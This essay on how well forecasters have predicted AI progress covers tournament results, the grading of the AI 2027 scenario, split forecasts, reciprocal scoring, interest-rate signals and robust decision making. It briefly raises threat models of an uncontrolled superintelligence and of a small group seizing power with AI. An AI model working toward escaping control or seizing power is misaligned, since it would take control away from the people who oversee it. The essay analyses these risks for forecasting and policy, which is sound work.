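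The mistake didn't extend to technology in general, since both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram that year, while superforecasters had expected 4.50 dollars and specialists 3.50.

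Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and another that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes. Both rules should fail in an abrupt transition, so their success here isn't a reason to use them to forecast one.

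Forecasts over a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people, mostly fairly junior and worried about AI, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 per cent, and the actual figure was 40.7. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research, but on a cybersecurity test they expected 62 per cent and the result was 82.

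The survey's participants did worse at forecasting effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of 16 billion dollars, but it reached 30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, which made revenue harder to forecast. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true share. These errors suggest that people can forecast machines' test scores and still misjudge their wider effects.

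Comparing these results with the 2022 tournament suggests that AI forecasts lose accuracy quickly, perhaps within three years. The comparison is rough, though, because different people took part and the later group had already seen the rapid progress that surprised the earlier one.

### Forecasters who revise as they go

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks specialists, superforecasters and the public for new forecasts every month. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that, in the first results, specialists expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast. The institute later corrected its account of one result because the question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would answer in future, rather than how likely something was.

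Between summer 2025 and April and May 2026, specialists and superforecasters both raised their average forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares their answers on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. The specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

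The same survey asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was 1.5 hours. The median specialist expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. Most of the increase that the median specialist expected by the end of the year had happened less than three weeks after the survey opened.

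The panel's median specialist also gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel's definition was roughly AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a comparable cost. If that agreement comes before 2100, the median date for it is 2050, with a one in four chance of 2039 or earlier. It is too early to score this forecast. The time-horizon result is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but METR's software tasks cover only a small part of what the definition requires.

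### A forecast with its own horizon

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which five authors published in April 2025, specifies where its authors stop trusting their forecast, which most forecasts of a transition don't do. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI speeds up its own research and surpasses all humans at all tasks by the end of 2027. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year at the time, though their median dates were somewhat later.

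They wrote that their forecast up to the end of 2026 was "substantially more grounded than what follows". Up to then, they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, better methods and test scores. After that, AI's contribution to AI research starts to change those trends, which they considered inherently much less predictable. They estimated that AI would take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone, but thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

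AI Futures Project also runs a role-playing exercise that starts at April 2027 in the scenario. Its *About Us* page explains that this is the last period that seems anywhere close to a robust prediction, because governments will then start to consider extreme moves. That reason would apply equally to a war between people, since it doesn't depend on the difficulty of understanding superhuman minds.

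The exercise has been run more than 30 times, so its outcomes can be compared a little like those from repeated runs of a weather model. Cyberattacks happen in every run, superintelligence usually arrives, and an invasion of Taiwan happens only sometimes. But the players all start from the same story, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

In February 2026 the authors compared the scenario's claims about 2025 with what had happened. They estimated in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Some individual results were:

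| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 (72% at the start) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 per cent figure depends on how one combines the results. A plain average over the 15 predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of them were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. An earlier review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that events were running only a month behind the scenario, because everything due by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. The scenario was then less than six months old, so a month's delay also implies that events moved at only about five sixths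 of the predicted speed.

Second Thoughts makes a more serious criticism, that the average hides the most important quantity. This is the extra speed that AI gives to research, on which the scenario's whole intelligence explosion depends. By the forecasters' own estimate, it was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. The gap seems to have narrowed a lot since then. The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The two figures measure different things, but the scenario no longer looks far too fast on this point.

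The authors revised their expected dates as the evidence changed, moving them later during 2025. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, moved his median date for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November 2026, AI Futures Project published a further update headed "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Revising a forecast is sensible, but a change of more than a year within a few months shows that the date was never very secure.

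### Errors of timing and errors of kind

A forecaster makes an error of timing when the expected event comes sooner or later than predicted, and an error of kind when something different happens. The participants in the 2022 tournament made an error of timing about the Mathematical Olympiad. They understood what it would mean for a machine to win a gold medal but thought it unlikely so soon. The strong unpredictability claim also concerns errors of kind. If machines surpass people ten years later than someone expected but then do what that person predicted, the claim is false.

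Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), was right about some kinds of development and wrong about others. More than a year before ChatGPT, he correctly predicted models that reason in written steps, broad controls on AI chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. But he has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

*AI 2027* mainly treats its errors as errors of timing, summarising them as a single pace and stretching the rest of the story to match. At 65 per cent of the original speed, its takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This method works if everything is late by the same proportion. But revenue was ahead of schedule, while scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only about a fifth of the predicted gain, so the world of early 2026 differed from the scenario in more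 than timing. A government that had prepared for one company with a long lead would have prepared for the wrong situation.

Detailed scenarios are bound to contain such errors. If a story has 20 independent details and each is 90 per cent likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 12 per cent. It is fairer to judge a scenario by whether its main mechanism holds when some details turn out to be wrong. Forecasters can also easily mistake an error about what will happen for an error about when. Cheap hydrogen may be late, or it may never come, and they can't tell which until they agree on a date after which the forecast counts as wrong.

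### Scores from quiet years

None of these scored forecasts extends past the arrival of machines that surpass people at everything. The records are consistent with accuracy declining gradually over time, but they would look the same even if accuracy collapsed at that transition. Tetlock and colleagues admit that whatever foresight they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

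The closest thing to an abrupt change in their study is the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. The 1988 list of possible nuclear powers didn't include Ukraine or Kazakhstan, which weren't yet independent. The 1997 list did, but by then both had inherited Soviet weapons and given them up. An upheaval can thus make a question important before anyone thinks to ask it. The old questions still had some use, since India, Pakistan and North Korea were on the 1988 list and later tested weapons. However, the main results combine the forecasts from 1988 and 1997, so they don't show how much skill the earlier group lost. The questions about borders, which the Soviet collapse would have tested much more severely, date only from 1997.

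The researchers also calculated how a nuclear war would have changed the forecasters' scores. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war within 10 years and 11 per cent within 25, while the others gave 13 and 18 per cent. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better, averaging 0.01 against 0.06. If a war had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Their record looks good partly because the event they thought unlikely didn't happen, and the same would be true of anyone who has scored well so far by dismissing a technological transition.

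A good short-range record may not help to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. Among forecasters in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no consistent link between accuracy up to 2025 and views about the risks to humanity by 2100. Tetlock's nuclear specialists differed from the other forecasters about the next 10 years, but the two groups gave almost the same chance of nuclear war within 50 years (29 and 30 per cent) and within a century (40 and 42 per cent).

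## How should forecasters treat questions that reach past a transition?

A forecaster may have to answer a question about 2040 before there is any record of forecasts that held up through a transition. She can still separate the part she can answer with ordinary methods from the part she perhaps can't.

### Splitting the forecast in two

Suppose the question is whether the world will use more electricity in 2040 than it did in 2025. Let t be the chance of a transition before then, a the probability of higher use without a transition, and b the probability with one. The overall probability is

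(1 − t)a + tb.

If the chance of a transition, t, is 30 per cent and the event's probability without one, a, is 90 per cent, the event's overall probability is 0.63 + 0.3b, where b is its probability if a transition happens. A forecaster who knows nothing about the world after a transition can let b be anything from 0 to 1, and the overall probability will still lie between 63 and 93 per cent. The width of this range always equals t.

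| Chance of a transition | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 91% |
| 30% | 63% | 93% |
| 50% | 45% | 95% |
| 80% | 18% | 98% |

If she must give a single figure, the middle of the range is the safest. At 78 per cent, she is at most 15 points from the answer she would give if she knew b, so her expected Brier score rises by at most 0.15², or about 0.02. When a transition is certain, choosing the middle can raise it by as much as 0.25.

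Even modest knowledge of the other branch narrows the range. If she thinks machines would probably need a lot of power, and puts b between 60 and 95 per cent, the answer lies between 81 and about 92 per cent. Doubt about t widens the range. If t could be anything from 10 to 50 per cent and b is unknown, the answer could be anywhere from 45 to 95 per cent.

The easiest mistake in forecasting electricity use in 2040, assuming no transition by then, is to simply extend current trends. The transition may not have happened because of a war or a ban on advanced AI, and either could reduce electricity use. The forecast has to account for those possibilities too.

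A related mistake is to treat a pair of conditional forecasts as a measure of cause and effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of deaths from COVID-19 with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate even if she is sure masks save lives.

The same thing could happen with a ban on advanced AI. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI turns out to be visibly dangerous. Governments have a 90 per cent chance of banning it if it does, and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Without a ban, the chance of a catastrophe is 40 per cent if AI is visibly dangerous and 2 per cent if it isn't, and a ban halves both. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 14 per cent given a ban and 3 per cent given no ban. Someone who compared only these two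 figures would conclude that bans raise the risk, although in this example a ban always halves it.

Karger and colleagues would ask instead what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. That question is about the policy's effects, but nobody can score the answer if the government doesn't adopt the policy.

### Questions that survive the change

Both halves of a split forecast need a definition of the transition that people can apply afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as when AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' labour. They worry that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that anything serious has begun.

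Their trigger still needs a rule for counting AI's share of research work. When AI takes over a task, the researcher who did it usually moves to another, so people may go on working full weeks however much AI does. A clearer method would be to list the tasks that researchers did in, say, 2025, with the hours each took, and check whether AI now does tasks that accounted for half of those hours.

The outcome also needs a careful definition. Physical quantities such as kilowatt-hours will probably keep their meaning, but a question about population needs a rule for whether copied minds count. A forecaster could count only living human bodies, name the United Nations as the source, and name a second source in case the first stops publishing. Even a clearly defined measure can become less important, though. If most minds in 2100 ran on computers, an accurate count of bodies would tell readers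 little about what they wanted to know. Forecasters can reduce this problem by asking separately about living bodies and copied minds running on computers.

No list can cover every way a question might fail, so a question also needs a rule for cancelling it, perhaps by a vote of judges named beforehand. Even in ordinary times, forecasting platforms often have to annul professionally written questions or settle disputes over them. Cancellation distorts the forecast, however. In the electricity question, suppose that b is only 20 per cent and that the judges would cancel the question after two transitions in three. The probability of higher use is 69 per cent, but it rises to 81 per cent if the question is not cancelled, because cancellation removes cases with a transition, in which higher use is less likely. A scoring rule rewards the forecaster for announcing the higher figure. Readers therefore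 need to know the chance of cancellation as well as the forecast.

### Signs that come early enough to score

Forecasters can also ask about events well before a transition, which are useful if their outcomes would change people's minds. Suppose again that the chance of a transition by 2040 is 30 per cent, and that some result in 2028 has a 60 per cent chance of occurring if a transition is coming and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. If the result occurs, the chance of a transition rises to 56 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The expected Brier score for the 2040 question is 0.21 without knowing the 2028 result. Waiting for the result lowers the expected score to 0.18.

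A result with chances of 90 and 80 per cent would lower it only to 0.207. Such a result might make headlines, but it would hardly help anyone forecast 2040. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that tournaments should measure how informative the questions are as well as how accurate the answers are.

Early signs that would show which long-run forecast is right have proved hard to find. In July 2025 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, one of its leading critics, attended a two-day workshop where they looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. The attempt failed, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The two sides disagreed wildly about the long run, but both thought that AI might match or beat the best people on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028,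 and that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Neither event would have helped them much in judging which side was right.

Their agreement didn't guarantee accuracy either. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, more than two years before that date, suggests that they were wrong about theoretical computer science.

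Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, propose a sign that may separate the two views better. Most tests of whether AI can improve itself use tasks with easily checked answers, and AI has progressed rapidly on those. Kapoor and colleagues instead give AI agents open-ended research tasks. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, and a change in the reviewers' verdict would count against the team's expectation that progress will be gradual.

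A forecaster who is right about a few early signs may just have been lucky. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to distinguish skill from lucky guesses. Since one improvement in AI can settle many questions at once, as it did in the 2022 tournament, 100 questions about AI may provide much less evidence than 100 unrelated questions would.

### Scoring answers that nobody can check

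Reciprocal scoring is meant to give forecasters a reason to work on questions that have no early signs and that nobody will be able to judge later. The organiser divides people with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to look for the truth, her best strategy is to look for it too.

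Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They can all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each outcome is stable because anyone who gives a different answer from the others loses the prize. But if everyone knows that one of the three always models carefully, and expects careful modelling to lead to the same answer, the other two can win only by modelling carefully too.

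In a more general model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. If her own best estimate is x and she expects the others to average y, she should announce

(αx + πy)/(α + π).

When a forecaster thinks the others' evidence is as unbiased as hers, she expects them to say what she believes, so she announces her belief. But if she believes the probability is 40 per cent, expects the others to say 10 per cent, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she should announce 17.5 per cent. A bigger prize makes her work harder, but it also moves her announcement closer to what she expects the others to say.

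Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions they could check. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including oil prices, temperatures and vaccinations. One group could win money for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better.

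In the second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated in summer 2020 how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams did not talk to each other, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the official count was just under 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Of 19 participants surveyed afterwards, 7 said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though on average the difference was only about 15 per cent.

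The study therefore shows that independent teams can agree and still be wrong in the same direction. For questions about a transition, this risk matters more than cheating or laziness, which an organiser can limit with anonymous teams and written explanations. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Someone who believed 30 per cent would have scored better under reciprocal scoring by announcing 2.3. But AI did reach the standard, so announcing 2.3 would have given her a Brier score of 0.95 instead of 0.49, where lower is better.

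Reciprocal scoring is still better than no incentive, especially for comparing policies, where an error common to all the forecasts may partly cancel. But the test against real outcomes covered less than a month. Nobody has shown that the method produces accurate forecasts of events decades away, and it can't supply knowledge that neither group has.

### Reading beliefs from interest rates

Financial markets might offer a forecast from people with money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that, under standard economic theory, the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later, or if they expect to die, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to persuade them to lend.

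A simplified version shows how large the effect should be. Suppose there is a chance p that by the time a loan is due, in T years, money will be almost worthless to the lender, because she is either dead or extremely rich. To make up for this, the repayment must be 1/(1 − p) times as large, which raises the yearly interest rate by

−ln(1 − p)/T.

For a 30-year loan, a 90 per cent chance adds about 7.7 percentage points to the interest rate, which would be hard to miss. A 30 per cent chance adds only 1.2 points, which might easily be hard to distinguish from the effects of other things that move interest rates.

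In January 2023, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. We can't tell which from the rates alone. The rates also predate GPT-4, and experienced forecasters' mistakes about AI in 2022 are a reason to doubt that bond traders knew better.

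The effects of different prospects on interest rates can also cancel out. Suppose lenders see a 30 per cent chance of a transition, after which a dollar would be worth nothing to them, and a 10 per cent chance of a long depression, in which a dollar would be worth four times as much to them as usual. The average value of a future dollar is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 1, so the interest rate doesn't change.

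*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth that brings more of the same goods makes an extra dollar less valuable, as the theory assumes, but growth can also bring goods that nobody can buy today. Someone who expected a treatment that would add 50 years to her life might save as much as she could to pay for it, and that would push interest rates down.

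Even if markets are efficient, interest rates could at best indicate the chance of a transition, t in the split forecast. Expecting extinction and expecting great wealth both raise rates, so rates provide very little information about what would follow a transition.

### Comparing policies across many futures

Governments and companies often need a decision more than a forecast. Scenario planning helps them decide by describing a few different futures and considering how a plan would do in each. A planner might combine two uncertainties, such as whether a transition comes soon and whether one company controls it, to get four futures.

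Some scenarios describe what their authors recommend. In 2026 the team behind *AI 2027* published *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would stretch development that might otherwise take one year over perhaps ten. Such a scenario is useful for showing what the plan depends on, such as each country's ability to detect cheating by the other, but it would be a mistake to grade it as a forecast.

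A handful of scenarios can easily leave out the future that matters. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation developed a more systematic method, robust decision making, for deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on a model or on probabilities. In 2003 they proposed that planners use computers to generate a very large number of possible futures, test each policy in all of them, and identify what the futures where it fails have in common. Planners then change the policy to deal with those failures and test it again, aiming for one that does reasonably well in almost every future, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

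Suppose a government is deciding how to help people who may lose their jobs to machines. The costs are invented and in billions of dollars. A policy's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the cheapest policy in that future.

| Policy | No transition | Late transition | Early transition | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| Large programme now | 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
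| Small programme that expands at a trigger | 10 | 45 | 80 | 30 |

The small programme is never the cheapest, but its largest regret is the lowest of the three. The planners would next look for ways it could fail. If officials argued for two years about whether the trigger had occurred, the programme's cost in an early transition might rise to 110, and its largest regret would then be 60, the highest of the three. So the government would learn to put more effort into defining the trigger than into refining its forecast of the date.

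Forecasters can also use the method to find how precise a probability needs to be. If the only possible futures are an early transition and no transition, waiting has the lowest expected cost when the chance of a transition is below one third, the small programme when it is between one third and one half, and the large programme when it is above one half. On these figures, someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 25 per cent should both wait.

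Robust decision making still requires someone to judge which futures to include, and adding a single extreme one can change which policy has the lowest regret. The computer model also has to represent the world after the transition well enough to evaluate each policy, but whether it can is uncertain. The method is more convincing for decisions whose effects come mostly before the transition, such as whether to set up an early warning system.

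### Prepare now, or build resilience?

Two long essays from spring 2025 start from much the same uncertainty but reach different conclusions about policy. In one, MacAskill and Moorhouse say an intelligence explosion is more likely than not by 2100 and could well start by 2035. They expect it to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, while people and institutions keep making decisions at about the same speed as before. They calculate that if the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

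Some problems can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if machines will soon do it far better. But other problems will arrive before machines can help with them, such as an attempt by a small group to seize power using AI. Others can only be solved early. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate and the change that makes it necessary takes only one, negotiations have to start before the change does to finish in time.

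One of their examples works only while nobody can predict the outcome. Before it is clear whether the United States or China will lead, both might agree that the winner will keep 80 per cent of the resources that superintelligence makes available and give the loser 20 per cent. Suppose each has an even chance of winning and values a share s of the resources at √s, so that each addition to its share is worth less than the one before. Without a deal, the winner keeps everything, and each side's expected value is 0.5. With the deal, it is (√0.8 + √0.2)/2, or about 0.67. Once one side knows that it has won, it has no selfish reason to sign.

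By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform society gradually, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. They also reject using probabilities of AI catastrophe in cost-benefit analysis. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases or precise model to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

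Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They want governments to reduce the uncertainty by paying for research on how people actually misuse AI, requiring reports of failures and protecting whistleblowers. They also want society to be able to absorb shocks it didn't foresee and keep working. Many of the measures for this, such as technical expertise in government and better defences against cyberattacks, would be useful however AI develops.

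MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend measures that would be good in many possible futures, and they argue that much preparation has little downside if the explosion never comes. So the two essays agree on a good deal. In the later statement published by Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors jointly supported independent audits and more government expertise, and agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

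The main dispute is over measures that would help in one future and do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and openly available models, which spread power and help defenders, but they admit that these might make a superintelligence harder to control. Limiting who can build advanced AI might contain a superintelligence, but they think it would be very hard to enforce and would concentrate power. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider ways to slow the intelligence explosion, including a strong lead for one group of countries. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a compromise would work.

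Measures like these are difficult to assess without using probabilities. Suppose that open models bring a benefit of 10 if AI develops gradually and a loss of 90 if it becomes an uncontrolled superintelligence. Open models are then worth having only if the chance of uncontrolled superintelligence is below 10 per cent. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends pursuing such measures cautiously for now, which makes sense only if that chance is low enough, even if no one states a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that any figure would be poorly founded, which is a reason to give a range and look for the threshold at which the decision changes, as in robust decision making.

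MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that preparation is worthwhile because it requires little sacrifice also has a gap. It holds for training civil servants to use AI, but slowing down AI could delay useful medicines, and if no explosion was coming, the delay would have achieved nothing. They compare preparation to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts, but whether insurance is worth buying also depends on the premium.

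By 2026 both sides were paying more attention to recursive self-improvement. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project had identified it as the source of their disagreement and expected it to begin within 2 to 10 years. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended his framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. This makes his forecast conditional on no such discontinuity occurring, and he and his colleagues are now trying to measure how close one is.

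### When to decline

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, refuse to describe the world beyond the gradual change they expect: "What comes after it? We do not know." They compare themselves with someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about preparing for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers. When supporters of *AI 2027* press them to describe 2035 or 2045, they answer that such scenarios make sense only to people who already hold the *AI 2027* view.

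A forecaster can reasonably refuse to answer when the words of the question would no longer apply after the transition, or when the evidence is compatible with every answer and readers would mistake any figure for knowledge. Refusing is harder to defend when a decision depends on the answer, because the decision-maker will then use some figure anyway, perhaps without noticing. Being very unsure isn't a sufficient reason to refuse, since a forecaster can express that uncertainty as a probability, such as 55 per cent.

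A forecaster rarely needs to decline the whole question. In the electricity example, she could report a 90 per cent chance of higher use if the agreed trigger hasn't occurred by 2040, a 30 per cent chance that it will have occurred, and no forecast for that case. The overall chance of higher use is then between 63 and 93 per cent. She should also say why she is declining, since a reader would respond differently to "the term has no meaning there" and "I have no evidence". If she reported 50 per cent for that case instead, readers couldn't distinguish her refusal from a considered judgement that the chances are even.

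Declining hard questions can also make a forecaster look more accurate than she is. Suppose she answers the 60 easiest of 100 questions, with an average Brier score of 0.10, and declines the rest. If an organiser gives her the baseline's score of 0.25 for each question she declined, her average becomes 0.16. Under this rule, declining a question improves her average only if she would have scored worse than the baseline by answering it.

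A forecaster who declines to answer also needs to name a date or an event that will reopen the question. Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be able to forecast further ahead once the world they describe has arrived. If recursive self-improvement comes first, they will need to look again much sooner. A forecaster who has already named such an event will know when to reconsider.
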